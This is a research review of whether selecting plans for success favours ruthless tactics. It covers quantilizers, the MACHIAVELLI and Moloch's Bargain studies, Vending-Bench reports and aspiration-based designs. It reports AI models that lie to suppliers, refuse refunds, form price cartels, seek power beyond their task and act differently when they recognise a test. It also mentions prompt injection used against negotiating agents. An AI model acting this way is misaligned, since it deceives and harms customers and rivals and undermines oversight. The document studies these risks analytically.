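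An agent that learned by trial and error to collect points committed more ethical violations than a player that chose actions at random, did more damage to other characters' wellbeing and gathered more power. Agents built on language models did less harm than the trained agent, and prompting them to act morally reduced the harm further. Pan and colleagues described some tension between reward and ethics but concluded that an agent can be both competent and moral.

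The benchmark has two weaknesses as evidence about human plans. The games' writers decided which actions would be rewarded, so a high score for betrayal may reflect only what makes a good story. Random clicking is also a poor stand-in for the choices people would make, so a trained agent can be more ruthless than a random player and still be gentler than most people playing the same game.

Later work has often used the games to study how training changes AI behavior or how to restrain it. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a version of GPT-4 behaved worse on several unrelated tests, including MACHIAVELLI, after being trained to write insecure code. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba et al., 2025) steered agents away from harmful choices without retraining them, and again found a trade-off between scoring points and avoiding harm.

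### Keeping the message that the audience preferred

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies something closer to choosing the best human plans. The two Stanford researchers used small, freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned to write from human text. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The researchers instructed them to stay true to the product description, biography or article.

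For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each picked the message they preferred. In a method called rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model further on the message most characters chose, together with the model's private reasoning, and discarded the other. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the characters had thought of each message.

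The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows the percentage of contests the trained model won, where 50 would mean no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1 | 50.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Elections | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
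| Social media | 55.4 | 57.5 | 52.8 | 52.4 |

El and Zou also had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for five kinds of misconduct. These are the percentages of messages that it flagged:

| Conduct | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
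| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The other two involved Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by 15 per cent after rejection fine-tuning and by 29 per cent after text feedback, although the posts became more popular.

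The paper's summary gives the results as percentage increases, which make some of them look larger than they are. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The sales gain, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, is 6.3 percentage points above an even contest. The rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback, is about three more flagged pitches per thousand. The figures for elections combine results from different models. The largest increase, a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation, comes from Qwen after text feedback, as does the 7.5-point gain in engagement paired with it. That rise amounts to about 31 more flagged posts per thousand.

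"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. A message counts if it contains a number or quantitative claim that is not in the source. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the source gave it as at least 78. This error concerns a serious matter, but it does not amount to a campaign of lies. The check for populism looks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which an honest candidate may use.

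### More than selection alone can explain

Keeping one message out of two is mild selection. The base-rate-over-*q* limit, with *q* at one half, says that it can at most double a tactic's share. A slightly tighter limit follows from the pairs. If a fraction b of all messages contain an invented number, the chance that at least one message in a pair contains one is

1 − (1 − b)² = 2b − b²

and the winners cannot contain more than that, even if invented numbers always win. For Qwen's social media posts, b was 1.66 per cent, so the limit is 3.29 per cent. Yet after rejection fine-tuning the share was 3.97 per cent. If invented numbers beat honest posts 60 per cent of the time, which is already a strong advantage, the share among the winners would be only about 2.0 per cent.

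The limit applies to the messages that El and Zou kept, and a model trained on those messages may not reproduce them in the same proportions. Qwen may have learned a general preference for vivid, specific detail and so included invented figures more often than the winning posts did. This would be a smaller version of the effect Betley and colleagues found, in which training a model on one kind of output changed its behavior elsewhere. A quantilizer would not have this problem because it only picks among existing plans.

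The other explanation is noise, and there is direct evidence for it. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and type of home instead of by biographies. The change of audience should not affect a model before training, but the untrained Qwen's rate of disinformation was 2.70 per cent this time, or about 28 posts instead of 17. After rejection fine-tuning it fell to 2.38 per cent, so the rise that broke the limit did not happen again. Text feedback again raised the rate, to 4.79 per cent in both experiments.

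Other results also changed with the audience. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Misconduct rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons, down from 18, even though the average gains in sales and votes were larger than before. If misconduct were the main way to win, we would expect larger gains to come with larger increases in misconduct.

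The misconduct that the checks found can explain little of the improvement. Rejection fine-tuning led Qwen to write 2.3 more posts with invented numbers per hundred. If each one turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, the win rate would have risen by 1.2 points, but it rose by 5.4. For Llama's sales pitches after text feedback, the same generous assumption accounts for less than 0.2 of the 5.9-point rise. Most of the gain must have come from changes that the checks did not count as misconduct, such as better writing or a style that appealed to GPT-4o-mini.

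El and Zou do not report how often messages with invented numbers won their pairs, which would be the most direct evidence. We can infer a likelihood ratio from the trained models if we assume that they reproduced the mix of messages among the winners. Llama's disinformation in campaign statements rose from 5.08 to 6.41 per cent, which implies a ratio of about 1.3. With the second audience it rose by only 2 per cent in relative terms, which implies a ratio barely above 1.

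These tasks should also have favoured deception more than most, because the characters saw two short texts and chose once. They could not return the watch case that turned out not to be silicone, warn other customers or look up the death toll. When El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, they chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925. The gain in appeal therefore carried over to people, but the participants never received the products either. El and Zou suggest that real users who can draw on outside knowledge might penalise fabrication.

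### A year of selling drinks

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, gives dishonest tactics more time to fail, because an AI model has to run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. Its score is its bank balance at the end. In a competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

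The test compares models that their developers have already trained in different ways. It does not train the models or select among plans, so it resembles a study of companies more than a quantilizer. The instructions also encourage ruthlessness. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, told models that only their bank balance counted and to do "whatever it takes" to maximise it.

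Models often misremember prices, so a false figure isn't necessarily a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Andon Labs has described the conduct of several Claude models, made by Anthropic, and GPT models, made by OpenAI. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed price cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate rivals' prices, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to the earlier behaviour. The table lists the models' conduct alongside their earnings.

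| Model | Average balance alone | Result in competition | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Faced earlier rivals | Organised a cartel, avoided refunds, invented supplier quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lost to GPT-5.5 | Invented supplier quotes and paid no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under $7,343 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Joined cartels and threatened price wars, but no lies found |
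| Claude Fable 5 | Under $7,343 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier, planned to make a rival dependent |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Close second to GPT-5.6 Sol | Joined or proposed cartels in every game, invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Beat Opus 4.7 | Quoted true prices and refunded customers, but joined cartels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Narrowly beat Opus 5 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it, paid some refunds |

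Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are listed as "under $7,343" because neither was in the top ten in September 2026, when the tenth-placed model scored $7,343.

GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a better-behaved model beating a worse-behaved one. Each model received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none, yet GPT-5.5 finished with more money. GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels in those games, but in a later set of games against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it never accepted an invitation to collude.

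Opus 5 came closer to showing that ruthlessness is profitable. It scored $11,182 running a machine alone, a record when Andon Labs published the result in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents that figure as a result of competition, but when Opus 5 competed in the Arena, it averaged about $7,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, according to TechFeed. A third competitor, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, made about $3,200.

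Refunds made little difference to those balances. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six games and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game, or 1.5 per cent of the winner's balance. Opus 5 saved much less by refusing nearly every refund than the $400 by which it lost.

Lying to suppliers could matter more, because the cost of stock affects every sale. Opus 5.5, a later model, was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. If the machine sold ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add up to almost $1,300 a year. An honest buyer might have got some of this discount by asking or by finding a cheaper supplier, but the example shows how a lie can make an otherwise identical plan more profitable.

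### Cartels between machines

The cartels had mixed results, much as human cartels do. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3 under Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 raised its prices for the main drinks by about a third after an agreement, and it threatened to start a price war with a rival that charged less.

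Other agreements collapsed at once. Inc. Russia describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's sales of water fell to nothing overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. Over all the games, Opus 5 broke the most agreements, 11, but did not win. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

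Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games but finished last. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs says its rate of collusion per email was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

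Some of these models also sought power. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for stock. Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted. It also planned to install a second machine, although its task was to run one. Nobody has separated the effect of these schemes on Opus 5's balance from the effect of its ordinary trading.

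### Ability and conduct changed together

Opus 4.8 stopped lying and earned far less than Opus 4.7, but most of the reasons Andon Labs found for the drop have no obvious link to honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, often left its machine nearly empty, and kept its prices too high when sales stopped. It also paid about twice as much for stock, which does have an obvious link to honesty, since invented quotes may have helped Opus 4.7 bargain. Fable 5 went back to lying and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

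In newer results, the link between conduct and earnings is even weaker. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, had the highest average earnings of any model by September 2026, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, and it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol and made $10,537. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but continued to lie to suppliers, and made $9,235.

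These reports describe how eleven models treated suppliers. Seven lied to them: Opus 4.6, 4.7, 5 and 5.5, Fable 5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Andon Labs found no such lies from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Four of the seven models that lied are among the five highest earners, compared with one of the other four, so the likelihood ratio for a place in the top five is 2.3. The ratio is 1.1 for the top three and zero for first place, because the highest earner is not one of the seven. It changes too much when the cutoff moves by two places to show whether lying helps. Models from one company also share much of their training, so there are fewer than eleven independent cases.

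The number of runs is also small, with most averages coming from five or six simulated years. Opus 5 led Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of plus or minus $2,094.

The simulation also lacked enforcement, one of the main reasons to behave well. Models could complain to management about their rivals, but every complaint received an automatic reply and nobody intervened. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, apparently to avoid a possible penalty from the simulation.

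Many of the models identified the task as a simulation, in which no real person would suffer. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it in the same run. A model that lies to a simulated wholesaler might still be honest in real dealings, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

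A model that suspects it is being tested does not always score better. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customer complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it could not get wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

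All of these models also earned far less than a strong human strategy would, which Andon Labs puts at an estimated $63,000 or so, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. At this level, a model can gain far more by keeping its machine full and finding better suppliers than by refusing refunds. There is no published set of human attempts to compare, so it is unknown whether lies and cartels would matter more among plans that already earn close to $63,000.

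### Warm and dominant negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition that started from plans people had written. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times over several kinds of deal. This comes close to a base distribution of human plans, since each entrant proposed a way to negotiate and the organisers could see how it did against many opponents. An average over so many negotiations also depends much less on luck than one founder's fortune or one election does.

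Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents did better on all the main measures of performance. Warm agents tended to express gratitude, use positive language and ask questions, all of which were associated with reaching a deal and getting more from it. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value being negotiated. But they also tended to have longer conversations, which were associated with failing to reach a deal.

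Survivorship bias can arise here too. In an invented example, two sides have $100 to divide. A warm agent reaches a deal 90 per cent of the time and gets $50 per deal, while a dominant one reaches a deal 70 per cent of the time and gets $60. Including failed negotiations, the warm agent averages $45 and the dominant one $42. Someone who looked only at completed deals would wrongly conclude that the dominant agent earns more.

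Some of the competition's measures also counted how the other side felt about the negotiation, which favors warmth by definition. But warmth was associated with better objective results too, so those measures can't fully explain its success. Warmth and dominance are also compatible, since an agent can thank its opponent for an offer and still refuse to concede, and being firm about a price harms nobody.

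A few entrants came closer to bending the rules by using prompt injection, which means writing a message that tricks another AI system into following the sender's instructions instead of its own. For example, the message might trick an agent into revealing the lowest price it would accept. Ranking these entries by the money they won would not penalize this trick unless the opposing agents had learned to resist it.

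## How the method of selection changes the result

A town that wants a successful fundraising plan can copy a campaign that raised a lot of money elsewhere, rank the proposals it has by how much it expects each to raise, or ask a language model what a highly successful fundraiser would do. These methods can favour ruthless plans to very different degrees, even when people would propose the same range of plans.

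Suppose that a hospital costs $10 million and that a thousand towns have tried to pay for one, with these invented results:

| Method | Campaigns | Raised $12 million | Fell short | Average raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeal | 900 | 45 | 855, at $8 million each | $8.2 million |
| Board takeover | 100 | 30 | 70, at $2 million each | $5 million |

### Copying the campaigns that turned out well

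Seventy-five campaigns paid for their hospitals, and 30 of those were takeovers. A town that copies one of the 75 at random therefore has a 40 per cent chance of attempting a takeover, although takeovers made up only a tenth of all campaigns and raised much less on average. The town can expect to raise $6.9 million, compared with $7.9 million if it had chosen at random from all the campaigns, including the failures.

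Some AI systems select in this way. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 design, learns from recorded runs of a task, each labelled with the total reward it earned. The user then asks for a high reward, and the system takes the actions that usually came before such a reward in the records.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the flaw with a game that has three actions. The first always earns 1 point, the second earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 points otherwise, and the third is a worse gamble. The recorded players chose all three equally often, so a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 point came from the second action. A system trained on these runs and asked for 1 point will therefore choose the second action a third of the time and average −0.17 points. More data doesn't help, because the runs in which the gamble failed are labeled with a different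 score, and the system ignores them when asked for 1 point.

The same thing happened in larger games. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the ordinary method won at most about 57 per cent of the time, while a corrected method won 81 per cent. In Connect Four, the opponent left the rightmost column alone a fifth of the time, and some of the recorded players had put every piece there, which presumably wins only when the opponent happens not to block it. The corrected method averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1. The ordinary method's best average is 0.2 in the paper's text but 0.8 in its table.

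The correction, called ESPER, sorts the runs into groups and relabels each run with the average reward of its group. A group containing only gambles that paid off would still have a misleadingly high label, so ESPER trains a second network to predict what the game will do next and learns to form groups that don't improve those predictions. Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of system can reliably achieve the requested result only if the labels carry no information about how chance events turned out. In the hospital records, all hundred takeovers would go into one group labelled $5 million, so a request for $8.2 million would produce only honest appeals.

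Later work supports this account of the problem but has not settled on a fix. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that learning from outcomes in this way finds the best policy only under strict conditions, including that chance plays almost no part. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) criticises one type of fix because its learned labels still carry information about luck. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several other fixes, including one that judges each action by how much better it does than the average action in the same situation.

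None of these papers studied ruthless conduct, but the problem affects any tactic whose results vary widely. Rejection fine-tuning also trains a model on outputs that won, and it increased some kinds of misconduct in sales pitches and campaign statements.

### Ranking plans by predicted success

If the town instead ranks the thousand plans by the money each should raise on average, every honest appeal ranks above every takeover. The takeovers had made up 40 per cent of the successes only because their results varied so much, and averaging removes that advantage.

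Averaging doesn't remove an advantage that a tactic really has. Suppose 960 of 1,000 proposals are honest appeals and the other 40 are similar appeals that invent a benefactor. Without the lie, the amounts the appeals would raise have a standard deviation of $1 million, and the lie adds $500,000 to any of them. About 8 of the top 100 proposals will contain the lie, twice its share of all proposals. A better predictor wouldn't change this, because the lie does bring in more money.

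The result also depends on how success is scored. A town that needs the full $10 million to build a hospital might rank plans by their chance of raising it. That chance is 30 per cent for a takeover and 5 per cent for an honest appeal, so all hundred takeovers would rank first, even with perfect predictions. Selecting by predicted success protects against gambles only when the score gives credit for partial success and counts the losses.

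Real predictors also make mistakes, and choosing the plan with the highest prediction favours plans that the predictor overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines this problem in best-of-*n* selection, where a language model writes several answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. The scoring model may be accurate on typical answers but wrong about unusual ones, so generating more answers makes it more likely that one gets a high score by mistake.

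If ruthless plans are harder to judge than ordinary ones, errors in predicting their scores widen the spread of those predictions, just as luck widens the spread of results. An error with a standard deviation of 0.83 widens the spread from 1 to 1.3. With that much extra spread in the earlier bell-curve example, ruthless plans made up 10 per cent of all plans but 46 per cent of those scoring above 3.

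*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the score of any answer about which the scoring model is uncertain, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. Applied to plans, this method would penalise unfamiliar ones. A scheme that few people have tried would drop in the ranking, but a plan to squeeze a supplier might not, because the human writing used to train the model probably contains many examples of it.

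### Asking for a highly successful person's plan

If a town asks a language model what a highly successful fundraiser would do, the answer depends on which plans the model associates with successful people, not on any score.

Suppose the model was trained on an account of each of the thousand campaigns, and the writers called the organisers highly successful in 90 of the 900 accounts of honest appeals and 20 of the 100 accounts of takeovers. If the model suggests plans in the same proportions as these 110 favourable accounts, it will suggest a takeover about 18 per cent of the time. That percentage would be the same whether the writers praised takeovers more often because they raised more money or because they made better stories.

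One comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a phrase like "Nobel prize winning research" works like a reward label, because it gives the model information about how the work turned out. Asking for a successful person's plan can therefore bring back the problem that Paster and colleagues found. Writers usually call people successful once the outcome is known, and some of those people were lucky.

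The wording can also reduce ruthlessness. Suppose the writers also called the organisers good people in 60 of the 90 admiring accounts of honest appeals but only 5 of the 20 admiring accounts of takeovers. A request for a good and highly successful fundraiser would then produce a takeover about 8 per cent of the time, slightly below the base rate. But the essay warns that the model may imitate someone who wrongly thinks he is good. An organiser who lies to donors for the sake of a hospital could easily be such a person.

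No published experiment has compared these three methods on the same set of human plans, so it is unknown which would select most strongly for ruthlessness.

### Loosening the threshold

The simplest remedy is to be less selective. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this makes a system safer only by making it less capable. A model that writes one plan as a good person would is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare among human plans. Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes both outcomes more likely. It may also turn up something that isn't human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

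According to the essay, selection also takes a lot of computing power. Researchers measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the field. Keeping the best of a thousand plans gives about 10 bits but requires writing all thousand. Its conclusion is that a larger model would probably be a better use of the computing power.

A commenter on the essay says that this misses the purpose of quantilizers. They were meant to be safer than systems that search for the best plan of any kind, when the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering, but not safer than simply imitating people. The commenter also considers the trade-off less important than the risk that the human plans were unsafe to begin with.

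The essay shows that the guarantee weakens as selection becomes stricter, but the danger does not necessarily grow at the same rate. It can even shrink, as with the bribes that speed up a permit but never produce a great success. In the bell-curve example with a spread of 1.3, keeping the top tenth of plans instead of the top hundredth roughly halves the ruthless share, but also lowers the average score of the selected ordinary plans by about one standard deviation.

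Even the weaker guarantee requires some knowledge of rare disasters. According to another reply, it fails if a plan's hidden harm can be unlimited. Suppose one plan in a million would do a billion dollars of damage. That adds $1,000 to the average harm of a human plan, and up to $100,000 to the average harm of a plan chosen by a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. A designer who had examined ten thousand plans would probably not have seen such a plan, and so would underestimate both figures.

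Loose selection can also become strict if repeated. One proposal in the same discussion is to ask a model for fairly good research, train it on the results, and let what counts as "fairly good" improve over time. The share of plans with an invented benefactor will grow from 4 per cent to just over half in eight rounds if they are 1.5 times as likely as others to survive each round and the model copies the survivors faithfully.

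### Filtering out ruthless plans

A town could also have someone read the best plans and throw out the ruthless ones. In the bell-curve example, 46 of every hundred plans that score above 3 are ruthless. If the person reading them misses one in ten of the ruthless plans, about 5 would remain alongside the 54 ordinary ones, so about 8 per cent of those left would be ruthless. Among plans that score above 4, 79 in every hundred are ruthless. The same miss rate would leave about 8 alongside 21 ordinary plans, or 27 per cent.

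Filtering also requires more samples. In that example, it takes about 440 draws from the base distribution to find a plan that scores above 3, and about 820, nearly twice as many, to find one that is also not ruthless. For a score above 4, it takes about 7,500 draws without the filter and about 35,000 with it, nearly five times as many.

These results assume that the filter catches successful ruthless plans as often as unsuccessful ones. But a threat phrased as friendly advice may be more likely both to get past the filter and to work on the people it is meant to frighten. If the filter misses three in ten of the ruthless plans among the winners, ruthless plans make up 20 and 53 per cent of the winners that remain. A second filter helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

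Power-seeking is also harder to filter out than lying. A reader can check whether a benefactor exists, but must judge whether organisers who keep their seats on a hospice's board have more control than they need.

If every plan that reaches the threshold is ruthless, a filter that removes every ruthless plan leaves none. The town then has to accept a less successful plan or abandon the hospital.

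### Charging harms to the score

Instead of rejecting plans outright, the town could subtract the harm they do from the money they raise:

score = expected money raised − price of harm × expected harm

A ruthless plan loses its advantage when the charge for harm exceeds the extra money it brings in. If inventing a benefactor raises an extra $500,000 and deceives 2,000 donors, the town has to charge more than $250 per deceived donor to remove the advantage. A charge of $100 per donor would total only $200,000, so the lie would still raise the plan's ranking.

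To set such charges, the town has to predict who will be harmed, including people outside the project, and how likely and how severe the harm is, then put a dollar value on it. If a takeover moves $4 million from a hospice to a hospital, a score that counts only the hospital's money shows a $4 million gain, but counting the hospice's loss as well reduces the net gain to zero.

Charging for expected fines is easier, but fines don't measure the harm to donors. A fraud that nobody discovers incurs no fine even though donors lose money, so the town would be rewarding plans for avoiding detection.

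The harm from gaining control is especially hard to estimate. A seat on a charity's board may do no harm for years and then let someone redirect the charity's reserves. Errors in these estimates also affect the ranking, because a plan gets too high a score if the town underestimates its harm. The quantilizer's limit still applies to harms that the town leaves out, but the charge doesn't reduce them.

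### Aiming at a level instead of the top

SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, is developing systems that aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one. In these "aspiration-based" designs, the user specifies a range of acceptable outcomes. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The system gets no extra reward for finding fruit at half the price.

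When the goal is a single number, the method balances actions against each other. Suppose the town wants to raise $8 million on average. The system may first choose any campaign, such as a modest one that should raise $6 million. It then finds a more ambitious one that should raise $9 million and chooses between them at random, with a one-in-three chance of running the modest campaign and a two-in-three chance of running the ambitious one, which makes the average exactly $8 million. In a longer task, the system repeats this at every step, with a new target for the rest of the task that depends on what has happened so far.

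Dima and colleagues prove that their system meets its target on average whenever the target is achievable, but their proof assumes a finite world that the system already understands. A system could also meet an $8 million target on average by gambling on a coin toss between nothing and $16 million, so they suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable.

The user can also set targets for how likely an event should be. For example, the town could require at least a 90 per cent chance of paying for the hospital and at most a 1 per cent chance that anyone is threatened. This limits a ruthless tactic directly, provided the system can recognise a threat and predict when one will occur.

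Many plans may meet the target, so the system can choose among them by how safe they are. One safety measure that Dima and colleagues suggest is how unpredictable the system could make its surroundings if it tried, which they relate loosely to power-seeking. Another is how far its behaviour departs from how people do similar tasks. They advise against minimising any of these measures completely, because extreme optimisation of a flawed safety measure can also have unintended results. Staying close to human behaviour would discourage bizarre plans, but it would not rule out the ruthless tactics that people commonly use.

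Aiming at a set level reduces the ruthless share somewhat even without these additions. In the bell-curve example with a spread of 1.3, ruthless plans are 23 per cent of those that score above 2 but 16 per cent of those that score almost exactly 2. With 1 in place of 2, the shares are 13 and 9.5 per cent. A high target still favours ruthless plans, because ordinary plans rarely reach it.

The designs are at an early stage. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* tested versions that learn by trial and error and found them promising in simple repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs, but called for further research.

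### Power-seeking without maximizing

Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that a system can tend to seek power without looking for the best outcome. Their results cover satisficers, which pick at random among outcomes that are good enough, as well as some quantilizers.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in some order, which gives six possible goals. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. Death is never more likely than survival, because the satisficer always survives under the two goals that value death at 0 and survives half the time under the other four, where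 death and one fruit are both good enough.

This is because survival leaves more outcomes open. For any goal that favours death, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple gives a goal that favours survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for any set of outcomes that contains several "copies" of a smaller set, meaning that one can swap outcomes between the two without changing the options as a whole. Their result holds for every selection rule that depends only on each option's expected value. They interpret reaching the larger set as seeking power, because a player with more options can do more.

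Their result doesn't show that selection makes power-seeking more common. Averaged over the six goals, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time, the same as if it had picked one of the three outcomes at random, so the average likelihood ratio for survival in this example is 1. Survival is common because two of the three outcomes require it.

Using human plans as the base distribution also makes the most difference at the random draw. The results for satisficers, best-of-*n* and quantilizers all assume that every available option is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose control of a charity's board makes 99 futures possible, while an honest appeal leads to only one. A system that draws futures at random will take over the board 99 per cent of the time. If it draws from a thousand human proposals instead, it will take over the board only as often as people propose it. If 10 of those proposals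 are takeovers and a quantilizer picks at random from the top 100, it will choose a takeover at most 10 per cent of the time, whatever its goal.

People choose their plans with outcomes in mind. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination. Human plans are more like driving to a destination, so they already include steps that help with many goals, such as raising money and finding allies. This is a good reason to expect some power-seeking in the plans before selection, but the amount depends on what people propose.

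The word "most" in their theorem also refers to an unusual set of goals. The set includes every way of reassigning the same values to different outcomes, even goals that nobody would set, such as giving the town full marks for an empty building site. A designer who knows which goals a system will receive can't assume that they behave like most goals in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli are concerned with systems flexible enough to pursue almost any goal, because a mistake in specifying the goal could then lead to many different outcomes.

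They acknowledge that their results don't apply to a system whose choices can't be redirected by changing its goal. A quantilizer with *q* = 1 is such a system because it copies people and ignores the score. As *q* shrinks, the score has more influence and the argument becomes more relevant, especially if the candidates come from a model that can write plans no person would propose.

Aiming for a particular level of success isn't enough to avoid the theorem, because the rule still depends only on expected value. The theorem doesn't cover the full design of Dima and colleagues, since their system can also use measures of how closely a plan resembles human behaviour and how much disorder it would make possible. Only a test could show whether those measures would have kept the organisers off the hospice's board.
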